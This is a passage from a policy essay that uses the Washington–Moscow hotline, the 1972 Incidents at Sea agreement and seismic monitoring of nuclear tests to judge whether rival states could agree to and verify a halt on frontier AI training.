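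Thompson considered the exchange two days later the hotline's best moment. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders who saw them could easily have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and explained what the aircraft were for. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told senators the next day that Washington had used the link "for the purpose for which it was invented". According to his testimony, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, the message also asked Moscow to inform Cairo, because the Americans at first thought Egypt had probably attacked the ship. Thompson recalled that Johnson's openness made a big impression on the Russians. Nobody can know what they would have done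 without the message, but it gave them a true and harmless explanation while the aircraft were still a fresh worry.

The morning of 10 June was far more dangerous. Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and Kosygin warned that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act, by military means if necessary. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that Moscow transmitted the warning at 8:48, the American terminal received it at 8:52, and Johnson had a rough translation by 9:05. That took seventeen minutes, compared with eleven and a half hours for Khrushchev's much longer offer in 1962.

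The message that travelled so quickly was a threat. Johnson sent a calm reply at 9:39, and he also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, had pointed out that Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would report the turn to Moscow at once. On the last morning of the war, the Americans were therefore relying on the Soviets to see the fleet move and understand what it meant, although short histories of the hotline tend to say that the Americans used the line in 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet.

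Neither leader could learn from the hotline whether the other was telling the truth. Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances about Israel did not match what was happening. Johnson's advisers suspected that Kosygin was right about the Israeli advance, and Helms tried to check through friendly countries that still had diplomats in Damascus. The tension eased when televised UN proceedings showed that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. By then, as Miller notes, the Israelis had taken the Golan Heights and were ready to stop anyway.

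One attempt to classify that week's messages labeled about 86% as crisis management, 5% as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear. These proportions are only partly reassuring, because they describe what the senders were trying to do, and a single threat was enough to cause the worst morning of the war.

### Later crises

Leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure in later crises. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message whose purpose, by his own account, was "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. The superpowers used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

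In November 1983 the Soviet Union mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for possible preparations for a real attack. The hotline might have helped clear up the confusion, but no record has emerged of either side using it. Moscow is supposed to have used the hotline in December 1984 to warn Washington about a missile launched by mistake, which came down in Finland, but there is very little evidence of such a warning.

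Miller concludes from cases like these that the hotline is "simply a conduit". A leader can use it to calm a crisis, or to frighten or deceive the other side. He adds that a fast answer can do harm when a slow or ambiguous one would have given someone room to back down. The Cuban crisis ended peacefully with the slow channels that existed before the hotline.

### From a link to a system of notices

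Supporters of modest agreements often hope that these agreements will grow. The hotline is a fair test of this hope, because the superpowers added two more agreements on communication within 25 years.

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to modernise the link with two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet. The circuits entered service only in January 1978, more than six years later, far longer than the ten weeks it took to set up the original link in 1963. The old cable stayed as a backup. Fax machines followed in the 1980s, and email in 2008.

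On the same day in 1971, the superpowers signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. Besides the notices of nuclear accidents and missile launches already described, each side pledged to maintain the safeguards it judged necessary against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. The agreement has no expiry date, and FAS notes that it names the hotline as the channel for situations needing "prompt clarification". This was the first time the superpowers had agreed that they must send a message in certain situations, eight years after they agreed to set up the hotline.

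In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed the next step, joint US-Soviet centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The group also wanted the centres to help manage crises, including ones caused by terrorists, and to give the two governments a place to discuss their nuclear doctrines. Washington and Moscow signed a narrower agreement on 15 September 1987. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe two national offices, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, joined by a secure line for the notices that other agreements required. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the plan, but CIA reports from the talks suggest that the Americans proposed several wider roles and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear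 matters.

The narrow version turned out to be very useful. In their first year the two centres exchanged 1,800 messages, most of them about missiles. They later served more agreements, and the American centre now handles notices under 13 treaties and other arrangements, some covering conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, with more than 50 partners. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow exchanged over 25,000 notifications. A person tests the line every two hours, and it stayed open after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when most other contact had stopped.

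The hotline did not cause most of this growth. The centres sent so many notices because separately negotiated treaties limiting missiles and warheads required them. The hotline between heads of government remained a separate system with no required notices. Even if an earlier link had worked well, negotiators who wanted to halt AI training would still have to agree on the halt itself. They would also have far less time than the twenty-four years between the hotline and the centres.

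### Did it prevent a war?

The evidence is not strong enough to support FAS's statement that the hotline "has proved its worth". Washington has never published a full list of the times the two sides used it, as the Arms Control Association points out, and governments choose what to declassify. Historians also cannot compare the Cold War with one in which the superpowers had no hotline. Better relations may have led both to new communication links and to the peaceful end of crises, in which case the links deserve less credit than they seem to. The spread of hotlines to other rivals is weak evidence that they work, since a government may want one for prestige.

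An investigation written to advise philanthropists found little empirical evidence that hotlines work. It reported high uncertainty, including about whether they make escalation more or less likely. It found no experimental wargames that compared crises with and without a hotline.

Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, has more confidence in the risk reduction centres. She and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence of cause and effect, and rely on two episodes. On 11 September 2001, when American forces went on high alert and the military link in the Pentagon was down, the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. In January 1995, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch of a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radars, and President Yeltsin spent several minutes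 considering whether Russia was under attack. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent to the Russian centre would have got through. This is a plausible guess, because the centre routinely passed on such notices.

Miller has no better proof than the sceptics. He defends the hotline as an insurance policy, cheap enough to be worth having even if it rarely helps. A calculation in the philanthropic investigation shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and that one in five such wars escalates from a limited war that kills a million people to an all-out war that kills a billion. A link that worked in wartime and prevented one escalation in a thousand would lower the chance of escalation from 20% to 19.98%. It would save an average of 0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million lives a year, or about 2,000. The inputs are only illustrative, and the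 result becomes negative if hotlines do more harm than good.

The calculation also assumes that the hotline would survive the start of a nuclear war, which it probably would not. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, wrote in 1991 that its designers had not built it to work in a war. Its terminals were in Washington and Moscow, both obvious targets. Ball's assessment is old and the details of the present system are secret, but nobody has shown that the weakness has been fixed.

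The hotline did not restrain leaders who wanted to make threats, and the strongest evidence of its effects concerns smaller things than preventing war. It cut the wait for an urgent message from hours to minutes. On at least one occasion, after the attack on the *Liberty*, a leader used it to explain an alarming movement of forces before the other side could act on a wrong guess.

### What this implies for a halt

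Ruhl envisions an explanation like Johnson's if an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea. The events of 1967 suggest that a channel can help governments explain such incidents even when they distrust each other, if the explanation is true and someone is ready to receive it.

A president who asked another government to stop a training run would also need to check that it had stopped. On 10 June 1967 both sides had sources of information besides the hotline. The Soviets had submarines near the American fleet, and Johnson had diplomats, spies and television. The leaders used the hotline to argue about events that each could partly see for himself. A president asking for a halt to training might have no comparable sources.

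The first morning of the 1967 war is also evidence against leaving a halt arrangement entirely unused. Four years of daily tests had kept the teleprinters working, yet the defence secretary did not know where the terminal was and nobody had settled how the leaders should address each other. The risk reduction centres avoided this problem because their staff handled real notices every day. The notices of training runs that Ruhl proposes could give an AI channel similar work. Practising the halt itself would be more expensive. Sending a test message to Moscow costs almost nothing, whereas a realistic drill would interrupt training on thousands of expensive chips, and some company would have to bear the loss.

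## The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement: did rules change how rival navies behaved?

Unlike the hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement restricted what naval commanders could do near the other side's ships and aircraft, so it is a better test of whether rivals will accept restraint while they go on competing. The two navies also met at sea often enough to leave a record of how well they followed the rules.

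### Collisions, close passes and mock attacks

In the first fifteen years of the Cold War, most of the dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes flew across it, and Soviet forces attacked them. By one estimate in Redden and Saunders's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012), the United States lost more than 200 airmen. The danger moved to the sea in the 1960s, as the Soviet Union turned its coastal force into an ocean-going navy.

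American and Soviet crews flew low over each other's ships, rehearsed attacks and deliberately bumped hulls, which sailors call shouldering. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a fatal case from 25 May 1968, when a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing the whole crew.

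Minor collisions could have political consequences too. In 1967 Soviet and American warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan, causing only dents and broken guardrails. According to Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet navy, answered that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

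### Eighteen days of talks in four years

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to FAS, or in April, according to the historian David Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The number of incidents dropped from late 1968 through 1969, then climbed again in 1970, when the Soviet navy sent more than 200 ships on an exercise called Okean.

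Redden and Saunders think Moscow probably changed its mind mainly because it feared escalation. With so many ships close together, a collision could draw in others before either government had time to react. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skill for command. The Soviet Union had also acquired spy ships and long-range patrol aircraft of its own, which American crews could harass in return. Relations between the two governments were improving as well.

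Naval staffs did most of the negotiating, in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical nature of the discussions and the negotiators' success in keeping politics out of them. The White House still watched the talks closely. After the first session, in Moscow in October 1971, Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff recommended a study before any second one, to be sure that the American position "would adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests" (*NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, 1971). A draft memorandum to President Nixon in the same file reported that the first session had met all the major American objectives. The Soviet delegation had agreed to postpone its own main concern, encounters between aircraft, which the Americans had no authority to discuss. The National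 Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 140* (1971) ordered the study a week later.

The coming summit helped the negotiations. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the two governments announced Nixon's visit to Moscow the same week as the first session. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, took the announcement to mean that they had a deal, because leaders want agreements to sign at summits. The second session took place in Washington in May 1972, days before the signing in Moscow on 25 May.

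The two governments wrote the rules in less than three weeks of talks, but they wanted rules only after a decade of collisions. This precedent therefore gives little reason to hope that rivals will prepare for a danger they have not yet experienced.

### What commanders had to do

Article II of the agreement required each government to make its captains follow the letter and spirit of the international regulations for preventing collisions. Under Article III, ships of the two navies that were near one another had to keep well clear to avoid a collision. They could not hinder the other side's formations or get in the way of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Formations could not manoeuvre in busy shipping lanes. The article also banned mock attacks, launching objects towards a passing ship and shining lights on its bridge, where the crew steer.

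Spying remained legal, but a ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and could not manoeuvre in ways that would embarrass or endanger the other ship. Both navies could therefore go on collecting intelligence at less risk to their crews.

Article IV applied similar rules to aircraft. Pilots had to approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution, and could not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Article VI required public warnings of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.

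During the agreement's first year, the two navies worked out signals that let captains without a common language explain what they were doing. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples from a later American instruction. "UY2" means a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" means it has received a signal but not understood it.

In a protocol of 22 May 1973, each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. This mattered to the Soviet Union because its merchant fleet had grown faster than its ability to protect it.

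The agreement required ships to remain "well clear" of each other but set no fixed distances. Article X left a committee to consider whether exact distances would be workable, and the 1973 protocol that grew out of the committee's first meeting included none. Naval officers could manage without numbers because they already shared a sense of good seamanship. AI developers have no comparable tradition for judging when a training run is too large, so a halt would need a numerical limit, probably in FLOP, which the parties would have to keep revising as algorithms improved.

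The agreement required ships exercising with submarines to display warning signals, but it also left out encounters between submerged submarines. Smith attributes this omission to American insistence. Underwater operations were among both navies' most secret, and a breach would have been hard to prove. A frontier training run is closer to a submarine operation than to a destroyer's in both secrecy and difficulty of proof, so the omission is a bad sign for getting rivals to accept similar rules for AI.

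### Complaints between admirals

Before 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union took their more serious grievances to the United Nations or the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union refused to answer to the court and could veto any Security Council censure, and the incidents continued (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018).

Under the agreement, the navies handled complaints themselves. If one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it quietly documented the case and, if it seemed serious enough, notified the other through a naval attaché, an officer posted to an embassy. Delegations led by naval officers then discussed the year's cases at an annual review, which alternated between Washington and Moscow. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes a rubber stamp at the American navy's headquarters that marked papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY".

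An airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage before the first review of the agreement, in May 1973. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Vice Admiral John Weinel falsely answered that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Weinel had just told his own delegation to be completely honest and to show no interest in secrets, and he never understood why he had given that answer.

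Privacy made it easier to admit fault. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral concede that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and would be punished. In public, the admiral would have had good reason to deny everything. But secrecy means that historians depend heavily on the recollections of participants, most of them American and proud of the result.

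The reviews continued through the early 1980s, when the two armed forces had no other direct contact. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, postponed the 1985 meeting from May to November after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that the navies were still meeting almost half a century after the signing.

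### Did the number of incidents fall?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The figures come from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and it is unclear who first counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, published in 2017, is the standard history. According to a review by Bogart, it lists about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and over 300 reportable incidents since then. The later total covers a much longer period and includes encounters with the Chinese navy, so the increase does not show that matters got worse. The lists average about nine incidents a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. Neither average is close to Pedrozo's figures, so the counts must be based on different definitions.

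Incident counts also depend on what crews report. The agreement gave both navies a reason to record incidents that they might previously have ignored, which would make the later years look worse. Crews also fail to report violations. In March 2022, the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, which left the navy with incomplete information for the annual talks.

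People who dealt with the agreement had little doubt that behaviour had improved. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and Winkler reaches the same conclusion about the agreement's first decade. Incidents probably did fall, but it is uncertain by how much.

The agreement may not have caused the drop in incidents that followed. Incidents had already fallen once, in 1968 and 1969, before the agreement existed. Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s, gave both navies less reason to provoke each other. Soviet captains were also gaining experience, and each side had learned that the other could retaliate against its spy ships.

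The best evidence that the rules mattered comes from the years after détente. By the early 1980s relations were as bad as they had been for years, and a more assertive American strategy was bringing the fleets into closer contact. Yet *Cold War at Sea* finds that both forces continued to behave correctly and professionally, with small exceptions. These included six Soviet violations that the United States alleged in the Barents Sea in April 1980 (Winkler, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, 2022). Better relations cannot explain the good conduct in those years, but captains' greater experience might.

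Two crises suggest that the agreement changed how the navies behaved. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and "they did". At the following year's review, the Soviet delegation worked hard to restore confidence.

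Foley's account shows how a rule can help even when a navy breaks it. The Americans could point to a promise that Soviet admirals valued, partly because their navy was the only Soviet service with such a relationship with its American counterpart. The admirals would have lost prestige at home if the agreement had ended. A rival government that gained nothing from an AI agreement except the other side's restraint would have less reason to repair it after a breach.

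### The Black Sea, 1988

In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They were asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they don't threaten it. The Soviet government denied they had that right there and called the voyage a deliberate provocation. Two Soviet warships then rammed the American ships, causing little damage.

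Both pairs of ships were carrying out their governments' orders, and none of the captains had misjudged a distance or misread a signal. The governments disagreed about who could legally sail through territorial waters. The 1972 agreement could not settle that dispute, because its rules applied to the high seas and left the question to other treaties.

Griffiths nevertheless treats the case as a success. The commanders could talk to one another as events unfolded, which helped them carry out hostile orders without a disaster. At the annual review four months later, admirals discussed the collisions frankly and made recommendations to their governments, which reached a political settlement the following year. The naval talks probably helped, but by then the Cold War was ending and both governments had stronger reasons to settle.

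The episode shows that incident rules would have limits if applied to AI. They may help when a system misbehaves and its owners want to explain, but they would do much less about a large training run that a government had approved and believed it had a right to carry out.

### A model, or the same contest in another form?

John Warner, who signed the agreement as Secretary of the Navy and later promoted the risk reduction centres as a senator, thought that it could be a model for others. He liked that naval officers ran it rather than diplomats. Britain and Germany made similar agreements with Moscow, and Russia Matters' *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* shows that later texts repeat much of the US-Soviet agreement with minor changes.

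Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University in China, is less impressed. According to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, Zhang concludes from the American records that each government cared less about solving a shared problem than about reducing incidents in a way that suited its own strategy. On this reading, the agreement did not ease the tension between them and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

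The documents support Zhang's account of the motives. Sonnenfeldt wanted to protect American intelligence gathering, the American delegation had no authority to discuss Soviet concerns about aircraft, and the rules did not cover submarines. The Soviet Union gained some protection for its merchant ships and recognition of its navy as a near equal. The Black Sea collisions show that the confrontation continued.

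The agreement achieved what the two nuclear powers had set out to do. Their navies continued to follow and spy on each other, but with a smaller chance of killing sailors by accident. The agreement probably lasted because it suited both strategies. If it had required either navy to stop surveillance or stay out of the Mediterranean, there is little reason to think either side would have signed.

The Incidents at Sea agreement is a weaker precedent for a halt than its reputation suggests, because the navies accepted rules that made their competition safer and let it continue. A halt would stop the part of the AI competition that governments and companies care about most. Supporters of an off switch can cite the agreement as evidence that hostile states keep practical promises, but not that they will stop competing.

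### Restraint in daily use

The agreement was in daily use, never on standby, and captains had strong reasons to comply with it. A captain who steered too close to a rival ship endangered his own ship and crew as well as the other side's. The other crew would see him at once and could photograph him, and their report could reach his superiors through the naval attaché. Those superiors could punish him, because warships on both sides took orders from their governments.

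An AI halt would have few of these advantages. A developer that secretly continued training would endanger itself only if the resulting system was dangerous, and it might meanwhile gain a lead over everyone who had stopped. Rivals would not be close enough to see what it was doing. Frontier AI also belongs mostly to private companies, whose managers don't answer to a government the way naval captains do. And an arrangement that went unused would not bring officials together every year, as Weinel and Alekseyev met, to learn how far they could trust each other.

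Engineers from both countries could copy part of this arrangement by meeting privately each year to discuss real incidents with deployed AI. They would then know one another if their governments ever needed to arrange a halt. The naval reviews suggest that such meetings can continue through very bad political relations when they stick to technical matters.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The most direct attempt to copy the agreement is the "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested in 2021. It would apply the 1972 approach to encounters involving autonomous ships, aircraft and other military systems, so that a machine's unexpected manoeuvre would be less likely to start a fight.

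Extending the rules to uncrewed ships is natural, because they can collide with a destroyer as easily as crewed ones can. Many of the old rules would still apply, such as those on keeping clear, mock attacks and signals, but discipline would work differently. The Soviet admiral whom Schoette heard could promise to punish a pilot, but a navy whose software caused a near miss would have to promise to change the software. Unlike a reprimand, a single correction might improve the behaviour of a whole fleet. However, the other side could confirm the correction only by watching how the machines behaved the next time they met.

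An agreement like this would suit Ruhl's example of a malfunctioning weapon in the South China Sea. It would not cover the training of the AI model that controls the weapon, which happens in a domestic data centre long before the weapon encounters foreign forces.

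## Seismic monitoring: did the ability to detect tests bring a ban?

A government can record a rival's underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, without the rival's permission. Of the three precedents, seismic monitoring is the most encouraging for people who want a verifiable AI halt, because detection kept improving and a treaty against all nuclear tests eventually followed. But the treaty came in 1996, thirty-eight years after the experts' meeting in Geneva, and for much of that time seismologists could detect smaller explosions than governments were willing to ban.

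### How seismometers recognise an explosion

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, which sends strong P-waves through the Earth. P-waves push and pull the ground along their direction of travel and are the first to reach a distant seismometer. S-waves, which shake the ground from side to side, travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger S-waves and surface waves than an explosion does.

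The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains how analysts use these differences. They first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then find the place, depth and time that best fit the waves' arrival times. An event more than about ten kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion. For shallower events, analysts compare the P-waves with the surface waves or, at closer range, with the S-waves.

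Small tests are harder to pick out because small earthquakes are so common. Each one-unit drop in magnitude means a signal ten times weaker. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and about 210 a day exceed magnitude 3. Mines also set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year.

P-waves weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, so the United States could monitor Soviet test sites from outside the Soviet Union. Distant stations may detect an explosion of less than a kiloton, but analysts need stations within about 1,600 kilometres to identify it. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling, which raises the smallest yield that a network can reliably detect.

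### The quarrel over inspections

When the experts met in Geneva in 1958, they had good records of only one contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada the year before. They concluded that about 170 stations on land and ten on ships could distinguish most earthquakes from explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would visit the sites of events that remained doubtful. Negotiations on a full ban opened in October, at the start of a testing moratorium that lasted until 1961.

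The United States had carried out more underground tests that month, and in January 1959 its delegates reported that the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would look like possible tests. The Soviet delegation suspected a pretext and at first refused to discuss the new data, but the American doubts were genuine. Seismology was a small, poorly funded science and could not yet support the system its experts had just approved.

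The US government responded by funding better seismology. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research programme in 1959, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set one up, called Vela Uniform. Federal spending on the field rose many times over within a few years. During the 1960s the United States also supplied about 120 identical seismic stations to some 60 countries, though none to the Soviet Union or China. Seismologists anywhere could use the records, and they soon found that earthquakes cluster along the edges of the moving plates that make up the Earth's surface. Research intended for arms control transformed seismology and gave many people outside government the skill to check official claims about Soviet tests.

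The negotiators argued about how many times a year inspectors could visit the other side's territory. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, while the United States wanted about twenty. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and Khrushchev was offering two or three, plus three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil.

Better science partly explains why the United States lowered the number of inspections it demanded. Vela Uniform's researchers found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than the Americans had feared, so fewer inspections would be enough. But the science can't explain why the talks failed over the difference between three inspections and seven. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and he believed that an American negotiator had already told a Soviet diplomat that three would be acceptable, which the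 negotiator denied. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with so few inspections, and his military chiefs opposed a full ban regardless of the number. The two governments also hadn't agreed on how large an area an inspection team could search.

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators set aside the problem of detecting underground tests and agreed in ten days on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each country could detect violations with its own instruments. It left underground tests legal as long as they spread no radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

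The partial ban ended the American, British and Soviet tests that had frightened the public most. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) traces the treaty to protests against the effects of testing on health and the environment. Pressure for a complete ban diminished once the fallout did, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, all of them underground. PauseAI's members might see their own fear confirmed here, since a limited measure made a larger one seem less urgent. But a full ban was not achievable in July 1963, and without the partial treaty there would probably have been more tests in the atmosphere.

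In 1959 nobody knew how to monitor a full test ban reliably. By 1963 seismologists knew much more, and the remaining uncertainty was an obstacle mainly because neither government was prepared to take a political risk over it.

### One reading, two yields

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the next agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow in July 1974. From March 1976, it limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could easily monitor a limit this high, and the National Research Council notes that they could do so from stations far outside the country being monitored. Governments could have chosen a much lower limit, but 150 kilotons let both sides keep developing most of the weapons they wanted.

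Measuring the yield of a particular test was harder than detecting it. Analysts start from the magnitude of the P-waves and use a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield)

The yield is in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. For most tests above about one kiloton, the National Research Council gives B as 0.75. The value of A depends on the region. It is 4.45 for the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada.

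Suppose the Soviet Union set off 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, and 0.75 times that is 1.63. Adding 4.45 gives a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who knew only the Nevada formula would subtract 4.05 from 6.08, divide the remainder by 0.75 and get a logarithm of 2.71, which corresponds to about 510 kilotons. A test at the legal limit would therefore appear to be more than three times the limit.

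The difference comes mainly from the rock that the waves cross between the explosion and the seismometers. P-waves lose more strength on the way out of Nevada than on the way out of eastern Kazakhstan. The rock at the explosion itself matters less. The National Research Council finds that, after correcting for the path, explosions in hard rock, in salt or below the water table differ by only about 0.1 of a magnitude unit. Even that makes a precise limit harder to police, because an error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about 36%, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 200.

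American officials knew that the two sites differed and corrected for it, but many seismologists thought the correction too small. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet tests had likely violated the treaty. University researchers, who had records from stations around the world, replied that the highest Soviet yields clustered near 150 kilotons once analysts allowed properly for the rock. The CIA revised its method in 1986, reportedly lowering its estimates by about a fifth. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

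The treaty contained a remedy for this dispute. It required each side to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But this exchange would begin only after ratification. A summary of an essay by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, says the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. These accusations blocked ratification, so neither side received the data that would have tested them.

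A limit on AI training could face a similar problem. If inspectors had to infer the size of a training run from indirect signs, such as electricity use, they would need to calibrate their estimates against runs of known size. The history of the 150-kiloton limit suggests that the parties should exchange data on such runs before they start enforcing a training limit.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

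Private scientists arranged the monitoring that the treaty had failed to bring about. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main test site in each country. By July, American seismologists were recording within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan.

The US government was not a party to the agreement. The Soviet Union was observing its own testing moratorium at the time, so the stations had no Soviet tests to record at first. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations could still record earthquakes, and later some chemical explosions, which helped show how well seismic waves travelled through the region. The stations' presence also showed that Moscow would now accept foreign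 equipment and scientists near one of its most secret sites.

Soviet secrecy had been an American objection to a full test ban for almost thirty years. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government relaxed that secrecy, the United States still declined to join the Soviet moratorium. The Reagan administration held that the country needed nuclear tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, an objection that better seismology could not remove.

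The administration did want better measurements of yield, and the two governments arranged a Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The teams lowered a cable into a hole close to the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without any assumptions about the rock between the test site and a distant seismometer. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions, so each government could compare the seismic magnitude with a yield that its own scientists had measured at the site.

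The governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, less than two years after the second explosion. For larger tests, the rules included on-site measurement, inspections and seismic stations inside the testing country. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

The joint measurements largely resolved the technical question at the core of the yield dispute. They were possible because each side let the other's specialists stand beside its own bomb, which neither would have considered in 1974. Even then, the measurements secured only a treaty that allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons to continue.

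### A ban without perfect detection

The tests ended for reasons that had little to do with seismometers. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, as protests in Kazakhstan were making the Semipalatinsk site politically impossible to use. The US Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992 over the objections of President George H. W. Bush, and the last American test took place that September. The Cold War was over, and both countries had less need for new types of warhead.

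Negotiations on a comprehensive treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. According to Hall, they made serious progress after governments extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, although China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed more tests first. The talks closed in August 1996 without consensus, mainly because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly instead, and it opened for signature on 24 September.

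The negotiators moved quickly partly because seismologists had started work long before they did. An international group of scientific experts had been designing a shared monitoring network since 1976, under the same disarmament conference. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, when no negotiations on a full ban were under way, and began a third in 1995. This is probably the best Cold War evidence for building the means of verification first and deciding later. The preparation didn't bring about the decision to ban tests, but it let diplomats write a tested design into the treaty when the politics changed.

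Governments also accepted that detection would never be complete. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no monitoring network can detect an explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT on the other side of the world. In 1959 the difficulty of identifying explosions of several kilotons had helped to prevent a treaty. In 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all signed one that they could not fully verify, presumably because a state would gain little from a tiny secret test and would suffer considerably if it were caught.

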